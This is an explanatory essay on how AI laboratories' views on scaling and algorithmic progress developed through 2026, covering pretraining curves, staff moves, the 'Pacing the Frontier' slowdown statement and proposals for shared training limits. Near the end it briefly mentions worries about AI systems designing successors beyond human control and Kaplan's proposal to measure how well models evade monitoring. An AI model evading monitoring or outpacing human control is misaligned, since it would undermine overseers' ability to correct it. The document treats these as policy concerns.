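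Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as rare evidence from a secretive company that pretraining still has room to improve. The exact shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted that it was.

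A lower score also does not prove that OpenAI used more compute, since better data or a better training method would lower it too. Under ordinary scaling laws, each gain takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so progress should slow. A sevenfold acceleration suggests that OpenAI found considerable improvements in method, though it may have made other changes too.

### Anthropic on algorithms and compute

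Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress (better training methods) had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time.

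This is striking coming from Kaplan, who led OpenAI's scaling laws paper, but it is closer than it looks to Amodei's position in his "Big Blob of Compute" document. Amodei gave clever new techniques very little importance there, yet an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the chips. Anthropic's scaling policy had counted such gains as "effective compute" since 2023. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

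10^26 FLOP is a large amount of compute, ten times what Anthropic told investors in 2023 it would need for Claude-Next and roughly three hundred times what GPT-3 took. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as McCandlish had confirmed. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may well have used more.

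Kaplan's comparisons show how much a model can gain after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining scores but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did, but it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149.

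Daniela Amodei made a related case in January 2026, when she told CNBC that Anthropic aimed to do more with less. She said the company had always had a fraction of its competitors' compute and money but had often produced the best models. This fits what Kaplan wrote eleven months later, but the president of the less wealthy company could be expected to say it anyway. Her brother had made a similar pitch to Anthropic's early investors.

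There is a further complication, which is that finding better algorithms itself takes compute. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple formula for this:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a company doubles its labour but not its compute for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, whereas doubling both doubles the pace. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute at the same time, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

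The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If the argument is right, though, a company that credits its progress to algorithms could still be relying heavily on scale. It would be spreading its compute over thousands of experiments, whereas Amodei fought at OpenAI to spend it on one enormous training run.

### Sutskever changes his emphasis

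Sutskever's case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that people carry a fixed belief in scaling from one employer to the next. He championed scale at OpenAI for years, then left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. That December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet and compute was growing faster than the supply of text.

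In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He thought the field was returning to research, though with much bigger computers, and he doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what AI could do.

He thought scaling had worked but was reaching its limits. He made these remarks while OpenAI's pretraining scores were flat, and he had been at the company for much of that period. Within a few months the scores were improving again, faster than before. OpenAI's figures count against the idea that pretraining was nearly exhausted, but they fit his call for new ideas better if improved methods caused much of the gain.

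His new view also suited his new company, which had far less compute than OpenAI or Google and so had more to gain if ideas mattered most. He may be sincere, but researchers' views can adapt to the resources they have.

Hassabis replied that his laboratory had never left the age of research. In December 2025 he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that the laboratory put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and in 2026 he continued to argue that general intelligence would probably require both. His reply is partly true. The Gopher paper of 2021 had already called Transformers a passing stage, and Chinchilla came from questioning OpenAI's recipe. But he left out his own doubts about language models, which lasted until GPT-3, and the years in which his researchers had to catch up.

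By 2026, leaders at all three laboratories were describing some mixture of scale and new methods. Hassabis had started with an emphasis on research, and Kaplan with an emphasis on scaling. Shared experience of what worked is a simpler explanation than staff moves, because no prominent recruit brought the mixed view to any of the laboratories.

### Colleagues and rivals who want to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

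The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of names that day:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Clark, Kaplan, Mann and Olah from Anthropic, Pachocki from OpenAI, and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Leike, Schulman and Sutskever also signed.

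At least eight of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper are among the signatories. Six of them now work at Anthropic: Amodei, Clark, Kaplan, Mann, Tom Henighan and Daniel Ziegler. The other two are Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Sutskever, who runs his own company. Laura Weidinger, who had signed DeepMind's Gopher announcement with Rae and Irving, signed for Google. If old working relationships helped spread enthusiasm for scaling, they could plausibly help spread caution too.

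But the list does not prove that anyone persuaded a former colleague. The researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper are now senior and well known, so organisers were especially likely to ask them. Many signatories have spent their careers at Google or Meta. The signatories also had an obvious shared reason to sign, since OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread alarm about the breach inside and outside the laboratories.

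The restraint was also limited, because the statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one later. The Decoder observed that the signatories agreed on little else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was partly a company position as well as a staff protest.

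The signatories mainly argued that no company can safely slow down alone, because less careful rivals would overtake it. OpenAI's safety team had used much the same reasoning in 2019 to justify scaling quickly. Seven years later, the signatories were using it to ask a government to restrain every company at once.

Pachocki turned the general request into a proposal that November. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI. Judging from recent progress, he expected further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be.

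One difficulty with a shared limit on error per token is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total error of 1.4. If one company's system splits the word into two tokens, its model's error is 0.7 per token. If the other's splits it into four, the error is 0.35 per token. The limit would stop the second company much sooner, although its model was no better.

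Kaplan objected instead that a limit on pretraining alone might encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety problems. He preferred to combine measures of what the finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on their successors they perform. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories to check these.

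This exchange is a better-documented case of influence between laboratories than any of the recent staff moves. Pachocki linked his call for shared safety measures to an essay by Amodei. Kaplan then released Anthropic's data, writing that he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Both documents are dated. Neither company had to hire anyone from the other, and the two men still disagreed on 4 December about what to measure.
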